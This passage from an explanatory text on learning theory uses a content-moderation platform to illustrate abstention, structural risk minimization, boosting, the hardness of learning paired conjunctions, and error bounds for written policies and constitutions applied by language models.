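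In *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, Edelman and Goel (2026) proved that the second figure can't be improved much. In their construction, the stream has √T blocks, only one of which, picked at random, is genuine, and the learner can't tell which. Within a block, one of √T different posts is harmful. Abstaining adds 1/√T to the expected loss, because that is the chance that the current block is the genuine one. Predicting "harmless" adds about as much, because the post may be the harmful one. Over T posts, either choice gives a total expected loss of about √T. They also give the first bound of this kind for halfspaces in the plane, about T^(2/3).

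These guarantees assume that one of the rules is correct. On the platform, an opponent could empty the version space by planting a K2 post after a K1 and a K5. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) drops the assumption of noise-free labels for cutoff rules whose labels are flipped at random. A single label then no longer proves a rule wrong, so the hard part is deciding when the evidence is enough to discard it. Random flips are still a milder problem than a target outside the hypothesis class.

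### Abstaining when no rule is correct

Gelbhart and El-Yaniv (2017), in *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient*, study which guarantees hold for a selective classifier when no rule in the class is correct. They call a classifier pointwise-competitive if, wherever it predicts, it gives the same label as the best rule in the class. If several rules tie for best, it must agree with all of them.

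The ILESS algorithm finds the lowest training error in the class and keeps every rule whose training error is within some slack of that minimum. It predicts where all the kept rules agree and abstains elsewhere. The slack shrinks as the sample grows, but it stays wide enough that, with high probability, the kept rules include every best rule in the class. When they do, any label the kept rules all agree on is also the label the best rules give.

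The lowest error on the platform is 3%. With a slack of 3 points, ILESS keeps rules with errors of up to 6%, which are the four best conjunctions and "d" with its variants. These rules disagree about K1 and K2, so the learner abstains on both. K1 and K2 make up all the harmful posts, 9% of the total, and the learner labels every other post correctly. If the company sends the abstentions to moderators, no harmful post gets through.

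Once the slack falls below 3 points, "d" drops out, the four best conjunctions agree on everything, and the learner stops abstaining and labels every K2 post harmless. With a VC dimension of 4 and 95% confidence, that takes about 74,000 labels. An earlier algorithm, LESS, would keep abstaining until about 2.2 million, because its slack doesn't take advantage of a small L*. ILESS abstains when the sample is too small to determine which rule is best. A larger sample settles that but doesn't make the best rule any better, so the company pays for more labels and gets more mistakes, although the guarantee holds throughout.

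Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy similarly criticize pointwise competitiveness as restrictive, and as not always desirable when the best rule in the class differs from the best possible classifier.

How often ILESS abstains depends on θ. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv call its abstention rate fast if, apart from logarithmic factors, it is at most L* + 1/m after m labels. They prove that a fast rate is possible exactly when θ grows no faster than a power of a logarithm. Under the same condition, an active learner that requests a label whenever ILESS would abstain requests labels for about a fraction L* of the posts it reads, plus a slowly growing number. To reach an excess error of ε, it must read about L*/ε² posts, so it requests about L*²/ε² labels, in line with Kääriäinen's bound.

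### Putting a price on abstention

A pointwise-competitive classifier must match the best rule's label wherever it predicts. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's weaker requirement lets the classifier differ from the best rule, provided that its total loss from mistakes and abstentions exceeds the best rule's loss from mistakes by at most ε.

They measure the cost with Chow's risk, named after C. K. Chow, who analysed it in 1970:

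probability of predicting wrongly + (1/2 − p) × probability of abstaining.

Guessing by coin toss is wrong half the time, so its expected loss is 1/2, while abstaining has a loss of 1/2 − p. With p = 0.01, an abstention counts as 0.49 of a mistake.

Such a small discount is already enough to avoid Kääriäinen's lower bound. Take two rules f and g, and build a midpoint classifier that gives their common label where they agree and abstains where they don't. On each disputed post exactly one of the two is wrong, so their average error there is 1/2, while the midpoint pays 1/2 − p. Its Chow's risk is therefore

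(error of f + error of g)/2 − p × (share of posts on which they disagree).

If f and g have nearly equal errors and disagree often, their midpoint has a lower loss than either. On the altered platform, the rule "v and a and not q" has an error of 5.9% and the rule "d" has an error of 6%. Their midpoint abstains on 11.9% of posts and has a loss of 5.83%. This is lower than the loss of the best conjunction, and it doesn't require the 320,000 labels needed to identify that conjunction.

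The algorithm starts like A². In each round it reads twice as many new posts as in the round before, requests labels for the disputed ones, and removes rules that do clearly worse than the best. If two of the remaining rules disagree about a large enough share of posts, it stops and returns the best midpoint, which with high probability has lower loss than the best rule. Otherwise each pair of remaining rules disagrees about only a small share of posts, so if θ is bounded the disagreement region is small and the next round needs few labels. The algorithm stops in Kääriäinen's hard case because the two rules there disagree often and are almost equally good.

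Apart from constants, the number of labels is at most

(dθ/p²) log²(d/(pεδ)).

This holds for every population, even when the best classifier lies outside the class. When θ is bounded, the number of labels needed therefore grows like log²(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². Even in the worst case for θ, it grows no faster than (1/ε) log²(1/ε).

The discount has to be positive. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy note that the 1/ε² returns for cutoff rules at p = 0. The comparison also has to be with the best rule that never abstains. Zhu and Nowak (2022) show in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* that competing with the best classifier that may abstain would restore the 1/ε², because the learner would have to determine whether the chance of harm is just above or just below the level at which abstaining becomes better than predicting.

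The algorithm rarely abstains when it doesn't need to. Suppose the class contains the best classifier and moderators mislabel a random quarter of posts. Then, for any discount up to 0.125, the algorithm abstains on at most a fraction 8ε of posts, which is 8% when ε is 0.01.

On the original platform, the ideal use of abstention is to follow "v and a and not q" but abstain on K2 posts. If each abstention counts as 0.49 of an error, the loss is 1.47%, compared with 3% for labelling those posts harmless. The theorem guarantees only that the loss is at most 3% plus ε, which the best conjunction achieves without abstaining. A midpoint of two conjunctions can't reach 1.47%. Both rules would have to flag K1 and one would also have to flag K2, but any conjunction that flags both kinds also flags K4 and K5.

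The midpoint of "v and a and not q" and "d" abstains on K1 and K2, which gives it a Chow's risk of 4.41% when an abstention counts as 0.49 of a mistake. It beats the best conjunction if an abstention counts as less than a third of a mistake. If a moderator's review counts as a tenth of a mistake, the midpoint's risk is 0.9%. But the algorithm removes "d" once it has proof that "d" is the worse rule, and after that it behaves like ILESS with a small slack. A company that wants this midpoint should search all pairs of conjunctions for the lowest Chow's risk on a labelled sample.

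The algorithm's constants are also far from practical. With an ε of 1 percentage point, a penalty of 0.49 for abstaining, a VC dimension of 4 and 95% confidence, the algorithm processes about two billion posts in its last round, unless it stops early. A lower penalty reduces the bound on the number of labels, which contains the factor 1/p², where p is 1/2 minus the penalty. This factor is 1,600 times smaller at a penalty of 0.1 than at 0.49.

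### An efficient version and its condition

Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm faces the computational difficulties of agnostic learning. It has to find the rule with the fewest mistakes, which is NP-hard even for halfspaces, and test whether any two of the remaining rules disagree about a post. Zhu and Nowak avoid both tasks by using functions that predict the probability that a post is harmful. Fitting these functions by minimizing squared error is quick for many classes.

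Their learner keeps every function whose squared error on the labels so far is close to the minimum. For a new post, it computes the lowest and highest probability that these functions give. If the whole range lies on one side of 1/2, the learner predicts the corresponding label. If the range lies entirely between 1/2 − p and 1/2 + p, it abstains. Otherwise, it requests the label. The number of labels requested again grows like a power of log(1/ε) and depends on a version of θ that, for linear functions, never exceeds the number of features, whatever the population. Zhu's (2023) dissertation, *Interactive Machine Learning*, extends the approach to neural networks.

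The main theorem assumes that one of the functions gives the true probability for every post. Under that assumption, the learner abstains only on posts whose true probability is close to one half, which Zhu and Nowak call proper abstention. Abstaining on these posts also keeps it from requesting labels for them. Zhu and Nowak construct problems on which any learner that requests a label for every post it is uncertain about wastes much of its label budget on such posts, while their learner does not.

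Moderators always mark K2 posts harmful, so their label isn't uncertain and proper abstention wouldn't protect them. A learner that met Zhu and Nowak's assumption would label these posts correctly and wouldn't need to abstain on them.

Zhu and Nowak also prove a version of this result for misspecified classes. Let κ be the largest error, over all posts, in the probability given by the best function in the class. If κ is at most ε, a more cautious variant of their algorithm keeps the excess in Chow's risk to about ε times their version of θ times a logarithm. This variant uses a similar number of labels and doesn't require knowing κ.

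This condition is much stricter than a small L*, because κ depends on the worst post, not the average. Suppose each available function gives one probability to the posts that a conjunction flags and another to the rest. The best conjunction doesn't flag K2 or K5, so both get the same probability, although K2 is always harmful and K5 never is. The best compromise is 50%, which makes κ 50 points, and no other conjunction does better. L* is only 3%, but the theorem gives no guarantee for any ε below 50 points. κ would be the same if only one post in a million disclosed an address.

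Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy's theorem has no such condition, but nobody knows how to run their algorithm efficiently for general classes. Zhu and Nowak leave open how much larger κ can be while still allowing an efficient learner.

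## Enlarging the rule language

If the learner can tell which posts are difficult, it can abstain and pass them to the moderators. The company can instead give the software a richer rule language. If a rule may join two conjunctions with "or", the class contains the platform's target, "(v and a and not q) or d".

### The price of an "or"

The 82 conjunctions form 82 × 83/2 = 3,403 pairs, counting each rule paired with itself. Many pairs amount to the same rule, so the new class has at most 3,403 members. The number of labels needed grows with the logarithm of this maximum. For an error of 2% with 95% confidence, the bound for consistent rules rises from 371 labels to 557.

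Every conjunction has an error of at least 3% on this platform, so a company that keeps the old rule language cannot do better than that. With the larger class, 371 labels are enough to guarantee an error of at most 3.0%.

With 30 features, the bound is about 1,800 labels for one conjunction and 3,400 for two. A small enlargement therefore requires relatively few extra labels, but the company doesn't know beforehand how large an enlargement it needs.

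### Letting the data choose the class

Structural risk minimization (SRM), which Vapnik and Chervonenkis introduced in 1974, makes this choice during learning. The company lists several classes H₁, H₂ and so on, usually each containing the one before. It gives each class a weight wₙ, and the weights add up to at most 1. From m labelled posts, the learner then picks the rule with the lowest value of

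training error + √((ln|Hₙ| + ln(1/wₙ) + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)),

where Hₙ is the class on the list that contains the rule and gives the smallest penalty. For infinite classes, the VC dimension replaces the logarithm of the number of rules.

The weights divide up the permitted risk of failure, as Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. The bound for class n may fail with probability wₙδ, and these probabilities add up to at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bounds for all the classes therefore hold at once, and the learner may choose from any of them. Its true error is then at most the smallest value, over all n, of

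(best-in-class error of Hₙ) + 2 × (penalty of Hₙ).

*Deep learning* (2021) explains that results of this form are called oracle inequalities because the learner does as well as if an oracle had told it which class gives the best bound.

Suppose the platform's list consists of the 82 conjunctions, the 3,403 pairs and all 65,536 labellings of the 16 feature combinations, with equal weights. If 3% of the sample are K2 posts, the best conjunction has a training error of 3% and the best pair has none. At 100 labels, the penalty for pairs is 4.0 points higher than for single conjunctions, so SRM returns a conjunction. From about 176 labels, the difference is below 3 points and SRM returns a pair. It never selects the class of all labellings, which fits no better than the class of pairs and has a larger penalty.

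The company can choose a conjunction at 100 labels without assuming that its policy is a conjunction. Sterkenburg defends the preference for simple classes as a strategy for learning from limited data, which can be sensible even if the truth is complex. But he stresses that the guarantee depends on the list of classes and their weights, and that the theory doesn't determine which list is right. If the company had given the conjunctions 98% of the weight and the other two classes 1% each, SRM would not have switched to pairs until about 806 labels.

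*A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) reports that practitioners rarely use SRM and often do better with held-out data. The company trains one rule from each class, then keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on held-out posts. The extra error from this choice depends on the number of candidates rather than the size of their classes, and the company doesn't need to know any VC dimension. On the platform, about 100 held-out posts are usually enough, because a single K2 post among them shows that the correct pair is better than the best conjunction.

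### Counting classes instead of weighting them

SRM has more trouble with an infinite list. The weights must then shrink towards zero, so at any sample size some classes have penalties too large for even a perfect fit to overcome. Pour and Ben-David (2025), in *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, replace the weights with a count. They treat two classes as equivalent on a sample if both allow the same labellings of it and of each of its parts. The growth function of a collection, τ(m), is the largest number of classes that remain different on m examples. Up to a constant factor in the second term, their learner's true error is at most the smallest value, over all classes H in the collection, of

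L*(H) + √(((d(H) + ln τ(2m)) ln²m + ln(1/δ)) / m),

where L*(H) is the best-in-class error of H and d(H) its VC dimension. The term ln τ(2m) is the same for every class, so no class suffers for being late in the list.

For the platform's three classes, τ is at most 3. SRM with equal weights also adds ln 3, so the new method offers no advantage there. It is more useful if, for example, the company believes that similar posts have the same label but doesn't know how similar they must be. Each similarity threshold then defines a class of rules that may be undefined on some posts. A sample of 2,000 posts contains about two million pairs, so at most about two million thresholds produce different classes on it. The natural logarithm of two million is only about 14.5, and the company doesn't have to pick a few thresholds in advance.

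Pour and Ben-David also construct a collection on which standard SRM fails. For every sample size m, there is a population on which SRM almost certainly has 50% error, while their learner's error is on the order of ln m/√m.

Their learner trains on subsets of the sample and tests each resulting predictor on the remaining posts. A thousand posts have more than 10²³ subsets of size ten, so the theorem mainly concerns the number of labels, not computing time. Learning can be easy even when the growth function is large. Pour and Ben-David give a collection with exponential growth whose union has a small VC dimension, so plain ERM on the union learns it.

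### A class that contains every rule

A company can avoid misspecification by allowing every possible rule, but by the no-free-lunch theorem it then gets no useful guarantee. Suppose posts are spread evenly over the 1.07 billion combinations of 30 features, and a single coin toss permanently fixes the label of each combination. The class of all rules contains this target, so L* is zero. After a million labels, the learner has seen at most 0.1% of the combinations. Those labels carry no information about the rest, so the learner's expected error is at least 49.95%.

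That figure is an average over all targets, so for any learner, at least one target gives an error that high. With infinitely many possible posts, the same argument works for every sample size, so no number of labels is enough for all targets, even though the class is guaranteed to contain the target.

A weaker guarantee, universal consistency, is still possible. A learner is universally consistent if, for every population, its error approaches the Bayes error as the sample grows. SRM achieves this with a list of classes that eventually comes arbitrarily close to every rule. But the number of labels needed to reach a given error depends on the unknown population, so the company can't calculate it in advance.

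Sterkenburg recalls an example by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David that shows how little consistency requires. Their learner memorises every label it sees and gives all other inputs the same default label. If the possible inputs can be listed one by one, this learner is universally consistent, although it never generalises. Consistency also allows the arbitrarily slow rates that Hanneke and Moran found for some classes. Bousquet and colleagues (2020) showed in *A Theory of Universal Learning* that such rates can occur even when the class contains a correct rule.

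SRM also has a guarantee that is stronger than consistency but weaker than the usual one. For any countable list of classes, each with finite VC dimension, the number of labels SRM needs depends on the rule it has to match but not on the population. Sterkenburg proves that ERM can't achieve this if the union of the classes has infinite VC dimension. The class of all rules on an infinite domain isn't the union of any such list, so this guarantee is unavailable for it.

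### Exceptions and decision lists

A company can modestly enlarge its rule language in several ways. Every class below except the first contains a rule that is right about every post on the platform. The last column gives the number of labels that the bound for consistent rules requires for a 2% error with 95% confidence.

| Form of rule | Rules, at most | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| One conjunction | 82 | 371, if one were right |
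| One conjunction with up to one exception | 1,394 | 512 |
| One conjunction "or" another | 3,403 | 557 |
| Decision list | 15,778 | 634 |
| Any labelling of the 16 combinations | 65,536 | 705 |

An exception reverses the rule's label for one exact combination of features. The rule "v and a and not q, and also posts with d and nothing else" labels all five kinds of post correctly. This repair needs the fewest extra labels here, but only because every address on the platform appears in a post with no other recorded feature. If someone posts an address while quoting another user, the exception doesn't apply. The rule would need seven exceptions to match the target on all 16 combinations. With 30 features, each exception adds about 1,000 labels to the bound and covers one combination in a billion.

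A decision list is a series of "if" tests, each on one feature, in which the first test that succeeds determines the label. Servedio describes a fast greedy algorithm that finds a list that fits all the examples whenever one exists. The platform's target can take this form: if d, harmful; otherwise, if q, harmless; otherwise, if not v, harmless; otherwise, if not a, harmless; otherwise, harmful. A moderator can follow these steps easily. But a list of single-feature tests can't express every pair of conjunctions. Representing "(v and a) or (q and d)", for instance, requires tests on two features at a time.

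### Votes built by boosting

Boosting keeps the simple rules and combines them in a weighted vote. In each round, a weak learner supplies a rule that is only somewhat better than guessing, and boosting gives more weight to the examples that rule got wrong before the next round. AdaBoost, the best-known version, needs three rounds on the platform if the learner always picks the best of the 82 conjunctions.

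The first rule is "v and a and not q", which misses the K2 posts. AdaBoost reweights the posts so that K2 has half the total weight, which makes "d" the best rule. That rule misses K1, so K1 gets half the weight in the next round, and the best rule is then "not q", with a weighted error of 23%. AdaBoost gives the three rules votes of 1.74, 1.72 and 0.60. K1 and K2 posts each get one of the large votes plus the small one, which is just enough to flag them, and no other post gets more than the small vote, so the combined classifier labels every post correctly.

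Ordinary boosting assumes that the weak learner can beat guessing by a fixed margin under every weighting of the examples. Inconsistent labels make this impossible. Suppose moderators mark a random quarter of K3 posts harmful. If half the weight is on the K3 posts marked harmful and half is on those marked harmless, every classifier has an error of 50%.

Agnostic boosting asks for less. It measures a rule by its correlation with the labels, which is the share it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. The definition in *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (2026) uses two classes. The weak learner takes its rules from a base class, and the final vote has to compete with the best rule in a reference class. For every population, the weak learner must with high probability return a rule whose correlation is at least

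γ × (the highest correlation in the reference class) − ε₀.

If γ is 0.2, ε₀ is 0.01 and some reference rule is perfect, the weak learner needs a correlation of at least 0.19, which means an error of at most 40.5%. If the best reference rule is barely better than guessing, the weak learner doesn't have to do better than guessing.

Conjunctions can meet this condition with pairs as the reference class, if the base class also includes the opposite of each conjunction. With +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, the labels that the rules "A", "B" and the opposite of "A and B" give always add up to the label given by the pair "A or B". This holds for any pair. The correlations of the three rules therefore add up to the pair's correlation, so at least one rule has at least a third of it. A learner that searches all the conjunctions and their opposites thus meets the condition with γ = 1/3, apart from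 sampling error.

*Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (2025) proves that whenever γ exceeds ε₀, boosting produces a vote whose error is within any chosen ε of the best reference rule's error. Fewer examples are enough if that rule has a low error. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* reports that the known upper and lower bounds on the number of examples now match up to logarithmic factors.

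The guarantee is relative to the reference class, so if the target lies outside that class, the vote may be no better than the best rule in it. Boosting also leaves the hard computation to the weak learner. Searching 164 base rules is quick, but with many features, the worst-case hardness of agnostic learning applies to the weak learner.

### Two conjunctions are hard to find

With 30 features there are about 2 × 10²⁸ pairs of conjunctions, far too many to try. When a single conjunction fitted every post, the software could avoid the search. But Pitt and Valiant (1988) proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can learn the class of pairs if it must return a pair, even when a perfect pair exists.

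Pathak's *Computational Complexity of Binary Classification* bases the proof on set splitting, an NP-complete problem. Given some people and committees of at least two of them, the task is to divide the people into two groups so that no committee lies entirely within one group. The corresponding learning problem has one feature for each person. For each person, there is a harmful post that has every feature except that person's. For each committee, there is a harmless post that lacks only its members' features.

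If a suitable division exists, one conjunction can require every feature in the first group and the other every feature in the second. Each harmful post lacks only one feature, so it satisfies the conjunction for the group that doesn't contain that feature. Each harmless post lacks at least one feature from each group, so it fails both conjunctions.

Conversely, any pair that fits all the posts gives a valid split, with each person grouped by which conjunction flags their post. If a whole committee ended up in one group, that group's conjunction would flag every member's post. It then couldn't require any of the members' features, so it would also flag the committee's harmless post, and the pair wouldn't fit. A learner that reliably found a fitting pair would therefore solve set splitting.

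The difficulty disappears if the learner may write its answer in another form. By the distributive law, "(v and a and not q) or d" means the same as "(v or d) and (a or d) and (not q or d)". Any two conjunctions joined by "or" can be rewritten this way, as a list of clauses that must all hold, each with at most two conditions. The learner can treat every such clause as a new feature and learn a single conjunction of these features. It starts with all the clauses and removes any that a harmful post does not satisfy.

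Four features give 32 clauses. After one K1 post and one K2 post, 13 remain, and together they label all five kinds of post correctly. The learner restricted to one ordinary conjunction had only "not q" and "always harmful" left after the same two posts.

This improper learner avoids an NP-hard search, but it needs more labels. With 30 features, there are 1,800 clauses and so 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible lists. The bound for a 2% error is about 62,500 labels, compared with 3,400 for pairs. For the mirror-image problem, TTIC's *An Introduction to the Theory of Machine Learning* requires on the order of n²/ε labels, where n is the number of features.

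The 13 clauses are also harder to interpret than the original pair of conjunctions. The pair gives two reasons for removing a post, that it is a threat or that it discloses an address. The clauses don't separate these reasons, so a moderator can't easily tell a user which one applied. To stop removing posts that only disclose an address, the company could delete "or d" from the pair, but it would have to change several of the clauses. With more features, the list of clauses may be very long, and it need not correspond to any pair of conjunctions.

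Allowing a few more conjunctions doesn't restore readability while keeping computation low. *Hardness of Learning DNFs using Halfspaces* (2019) reports that the problem stays NP-hard if the learner may join any fixed number of conjunctions with "or", and proves the same for functions of any fixed number of halfspaces. The clause method also needs accurate labels. If a moderator marks one K5 post harmful, the learner removes every clause that K5 fails, and its rule then flags all K5 posts.

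### Missing features

An "or" can't make up for a missing feature, as the version of the platform without recorded addresses showed. On this platform, the new feature doesn't reduce L* without the "or" either:

| | One conjunction | One conjunction "or" another |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses not recorded | 3% | 3% |
| Addresses recorded | 3% | 0% |

A company that tested the new feature and the richer language separately would see no improvement in L* from either and might reject both, so it has to test them together.

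### Revising the language after seeing the errors

A company often discovers what its rule language lacks by reading a fitted rule's mistakes. Suppose it fits a conjunction to 557 posts, notices that the missed posts all disclose an address, allows an "or" and fits a pair to the same posts. The bound of 557 labels no longer applies, because it assumes the company chose the set of 3,403 pairs before seeing the data. With different posts, the company might have noticed another pattern and added other rules.

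In an extreme case that Sterkenburg discusses, someone sees the sample, writes a rule that fits it perfectly, and adds the rule to the SRM list as its own class. The class has a small penalty because it has only one member, so SRM selects it. A rule written this way would fit perfectly even if every label had come from a coin toss. A valid penalty would have to cover every rule they might have added after seeing a different sample.

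Before it collects the labels, the company can list every extension it would consider and give each a weight. Or it can test the revised rule on fresh random posts. Because the rule is fixed before the test, the size of the class it came from doesn't matter. If the rule makes no mistakes on 150 of these posts, its true error is at most 2% with 95% confidence.

If the rule fails and the company uses the new mistakes to revise it again, those 150 posts have become training data, and the company needs a fresh set to test the next version. Each test also has some chance of passing a bad rule. To keep the total chance below 5% over ten planned rounds, the company can allow 0.5% per round, which raises the number of fresh posts needed each time to 265.

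## Rules in ordinary language applied by a language model

Conjunctions, pairs and decision lists can use only the features that the software records. A company can avoid this limit by writing its policy in ordinary English and having a language model apply it to each post. The model reads the whole post, so a home address doesn't need a feature of its own, and English can easily express "or". The class still may not contain the target, even though the moderators also work from a written policy, because the text labels posts only through the model that applies it. The true error is therefore that of the text and model together, and this combination can be wrong even when the moderators agree with every word of the text.

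### What a written policy leaves open

Suppose the platform's policy consists of three sentences:

- Remove posts that threaten the person they address.
- Leave up posts that quote someone else.
- Remove posts that disclose a home address.

A K3 post repeats someone else's threat, so both the sentence about threats and the sentence about quotations apply to it. The policy doesn't specify which takes precedence. If the sentence about threats does, the software removes every K3 post and has a true error of 4%. If the sentence about quotations does, the software labels all five kinds of post correctly.

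No sentence in the policy applies to K4 and K5 posts, which make up 87% of posts on the platform. Most readers would assume that a post stays up unless a rule forbids it, but the policy doesn't include this default. A system that removed posts unless a rule allowed them would be wrong about every K4 and K5 post.

The company could rank the sentences, putting the one about addresses first, then quotations, then threats, and leave every other post up. The policy would then be a decision list that matches the target on all 16 feature combinations. Any other order gets some combination wrong. For example, putting quotations first would leave up a post that quotes somebody's home address.

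A ranking still doesn't settle whether "you'll regret this" is a threat. The model has to classify the phrase, and another model may classify it differently. The hypothesis therefore includes the policy, the model, its settings and the rest of its instructions. If the supplier updates the model, the company has a new rule even though nobody has edited the policy.

If a company keeps one model and can choose any text, L* is the lowest true error any text achieves with that model. It may be above zero because no wording gets the model to treat quoted threats correctly. The same texts may have a different L* with another model.

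### Counting the possible texts

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000^200 texts of 200 tokens. The natural logarithm of that number is about 2,303, compared with 4.4 for the 82 conjunctions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the company needs about 461,000 labels to be 95% confident that the training error of every such text is within 5 points of its true error.

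A company needs far fewer labeled posts if it writes the policy before seeing the labels. For one fixed policy and model, 1,000 fresh random posts are enough to estimate the true error to within 4.3 percentage points. The same posts can test ten wordings, all fixed in advance, to within 5.5 points each. But if someone edits the policy after reading the mistakes, those posts become training data, as they do when a company revises its rule language.

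Most of the 100,000^200 texts are gibberish that nobody would use as a policy. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, took advantage of this by using a language model as the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound. Each text's prior weight is the probability the language model gives it, and ln(1/probability) replaces ln|H|. If the tokens of a 200-token policy have a typical probability of 1/8, this term falls from 2,303 to 416, and the number of labels needed falls to about 84,000.

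Akinwande and colleagues tested the idea on CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. They used existing short descriptions of the classes or searched for new ones, and CLIP assigned each image to the class whose description fitted best. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, their bound on the error was 32%, within 6 percentage points of the test error. Earlier bounds for neural networks whose prior also didn't depend on the data were 93% or higher.

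Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) report in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* that this method gives error bounds above 100% with fewer than about 1,000 examples. They made the prior more informative by giving the language model a short description of the task before it assigned probabilities. They then searched for good prompts on ETHOS, a set of online comments labelled for hate speech. With 160 examples, their best bound was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and the test error was 11.2%. A company with 160 labelled examples would do better to choose its prompt without them and use them all as a test set. Hoeffding's inequality would then put the true error at most 8.5 percentage points above the observed error, at the same confidence.

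The prompt with the best bound was "Is this hate speech?" When Madras and colleagues searched for accuracy alone, they got a much longer prompt, which listed characteristics such as race and religion, required an intent to harm, and had a bound above 100%. The short prompt has the better bound partly because it leaves the definition of hate speech to the model. PAC-Bayes adds no penalty for what the model already contains, provided the model is fixed before anyone draws the data. That condition may not hold here, because ETHOS is public and the model may have seen some of its comments in training. A company whose policy differs from the model's usual notion of hate speech has to write the difference into the prompt, which makes the prompt longer and the bound weaker.

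### From decisions to a written policy

Some organisations have thousands of past decisions but no text that explains them. Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, has a language model judge responses by a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from the judgments and look for the list. Their data are pairs of chatbot responses, each with a record of which response a person preferred. For a fixed model, they want a list of at most n principles with which the model reproduces as many of these choices as possible. This is ERM over texts. Nobody can try every text, so their algorithm searches in five steps:

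1. A language model looks at a pair and the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, voting for one of the two responses or marking the principle as not relevant.
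5. The algorithm discards principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

A model is then given the finished constitution in its prompt and judges new pairs. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that a constitution may be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, which leaves the model room to interpret it.

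One of their experiments shows that the results depend on which model applies the constitution. They used 65 training pairs and 65 test pairs from AlpacaEval, a set of human judgments of chatbot responses. GPT-4o matched people's choices about equally well with and without a constitution, so its accuracy there is not evidence that the constitution captured the raters' reasons. They then reversed every choice, so that a good constitution had to go against the model's usual preferences. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution and 66% with one. GPT-3.5-Turbo, using the same constitutions, did no better than chance.

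### The same principles applied in different ways

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result depends on the way a system combines the principles. They used three datasets of human preferences (AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM) and six language models. For each of the 18 combinations, they generated principles from the training pairs and selected the 30 whose majority vote best matched people's choices. They then applied these principles to held-out pairs in five ways.

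One method gave a language model the whole list of principles and asked it to choose a response. The other four combined the principles' separate votes. A priority vote uses only the vote of the most accurate principle that applies. The decision tree and the boosted trees, which add up many small trees, learned from the training pairs how to combine the votes.

The study also tested a method that refines the principles. It drops weak candidate principles early. For each mediocre one, it shows the model cases where the principle succeeded and failed, and asks for a better version. Many of the resulting principles include exceptions; one is to prefer concrete details "except when the prompt requests brevity".

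| Way of applying the principles | Held-out choices reproduced, original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Priority vote | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Boosted trees | 61.3% | 64.6% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The judge and the majority vote use the same 30 sentences but are quite different rules. With the original principles, they chose the same response on 73.4% of pairs. On the other 26.6%, exactly one of them matched the person's choice. Their overall accuracies imply that the judge alone was right on about 15% of all pairs, and the vote alone on about 11%.

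After refinement, the agreement rose to 78.4% and the accuracy gap shrank to less than a point, well within the uncertainty. Clifford and colleagues infer that some of the judge's original advantage came from the judge itself. A language model, unlike a majority vote, can ignore a poor principle or add a criterion that isn't on the list, but it had less to add once the principles were clearer.

The decision tree may have performed poorly because of the kind of rules it can express. Clifford and colleagues prove that a tree needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) leaves to compute a majority of d votes, which is 16,384 leaves for 29 principles. A priority vote over 29 principles needs only 59 leaves. A tree small enough to read therefore can't represent the majority vote, even if that is the best way to combine the principles.

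Models also disagreed about individual principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of responses, they favoured the same response 72.2% of the time for the original principles and 73.0% for the refined ones, so refinement hardly changed agreement. A single model that judged the same cases repeatedly agreed with itself 80.5% of the time. Much of the disagreement between models is therefore inconsistency within each model, but the gap of 7 or 8 points suggests that they also interpret the principles differently.

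A list of principles may reproduce people's choices but misstate their reasons. On PRISM, constitutions from DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices. DeepSeek's principles were largely about relationships and understanding the user's concerns, while GPT-4o-mini's were more about inviting further discussion and giving practical advice.

### Disagreement among raters or a limit of the rules

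Even the best method failed to reproduce about a third of the choices. Some of this is estimation error, since the majority vote with the original principles matched 69.5% of the training choices but only 60.7% of the held-out ones. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, because the vote was also wrong on about 30% of the training pairs used to select the principles.

Disagreement among raters could account for much of the remaining error. If two people would choose differently on 30% of pairs, then by the same calculation as for two moderators, the lowest error any method could reach would be between 15% and 30%. The error after refinement is 34.5%, so the principles, the way the system applies them and the limited training data would together account for about 5 to 20 points of it.

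The study doesn't determine how large each share is. Comparing the judge with the majority vote doesn't help, because each was wrong on about 24% of pairs both before and after refinement. The raters may have made unusual choices on those pairs, or the lists may all lack the same consideration.

Two further measurements would help identify the source of the error. AlpacaEval includes judgments by four people on each pair, so researchers could calculate how often the raters disagree. They could also train an unrestricted model on the same choices. If that model reproduced 75% of the held-out choices, rater disagreement could explain at most 25 points of the error. The other 9 or 10 would come from the principles or from how the system finds and applies them.

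### Fitting weights to the rules

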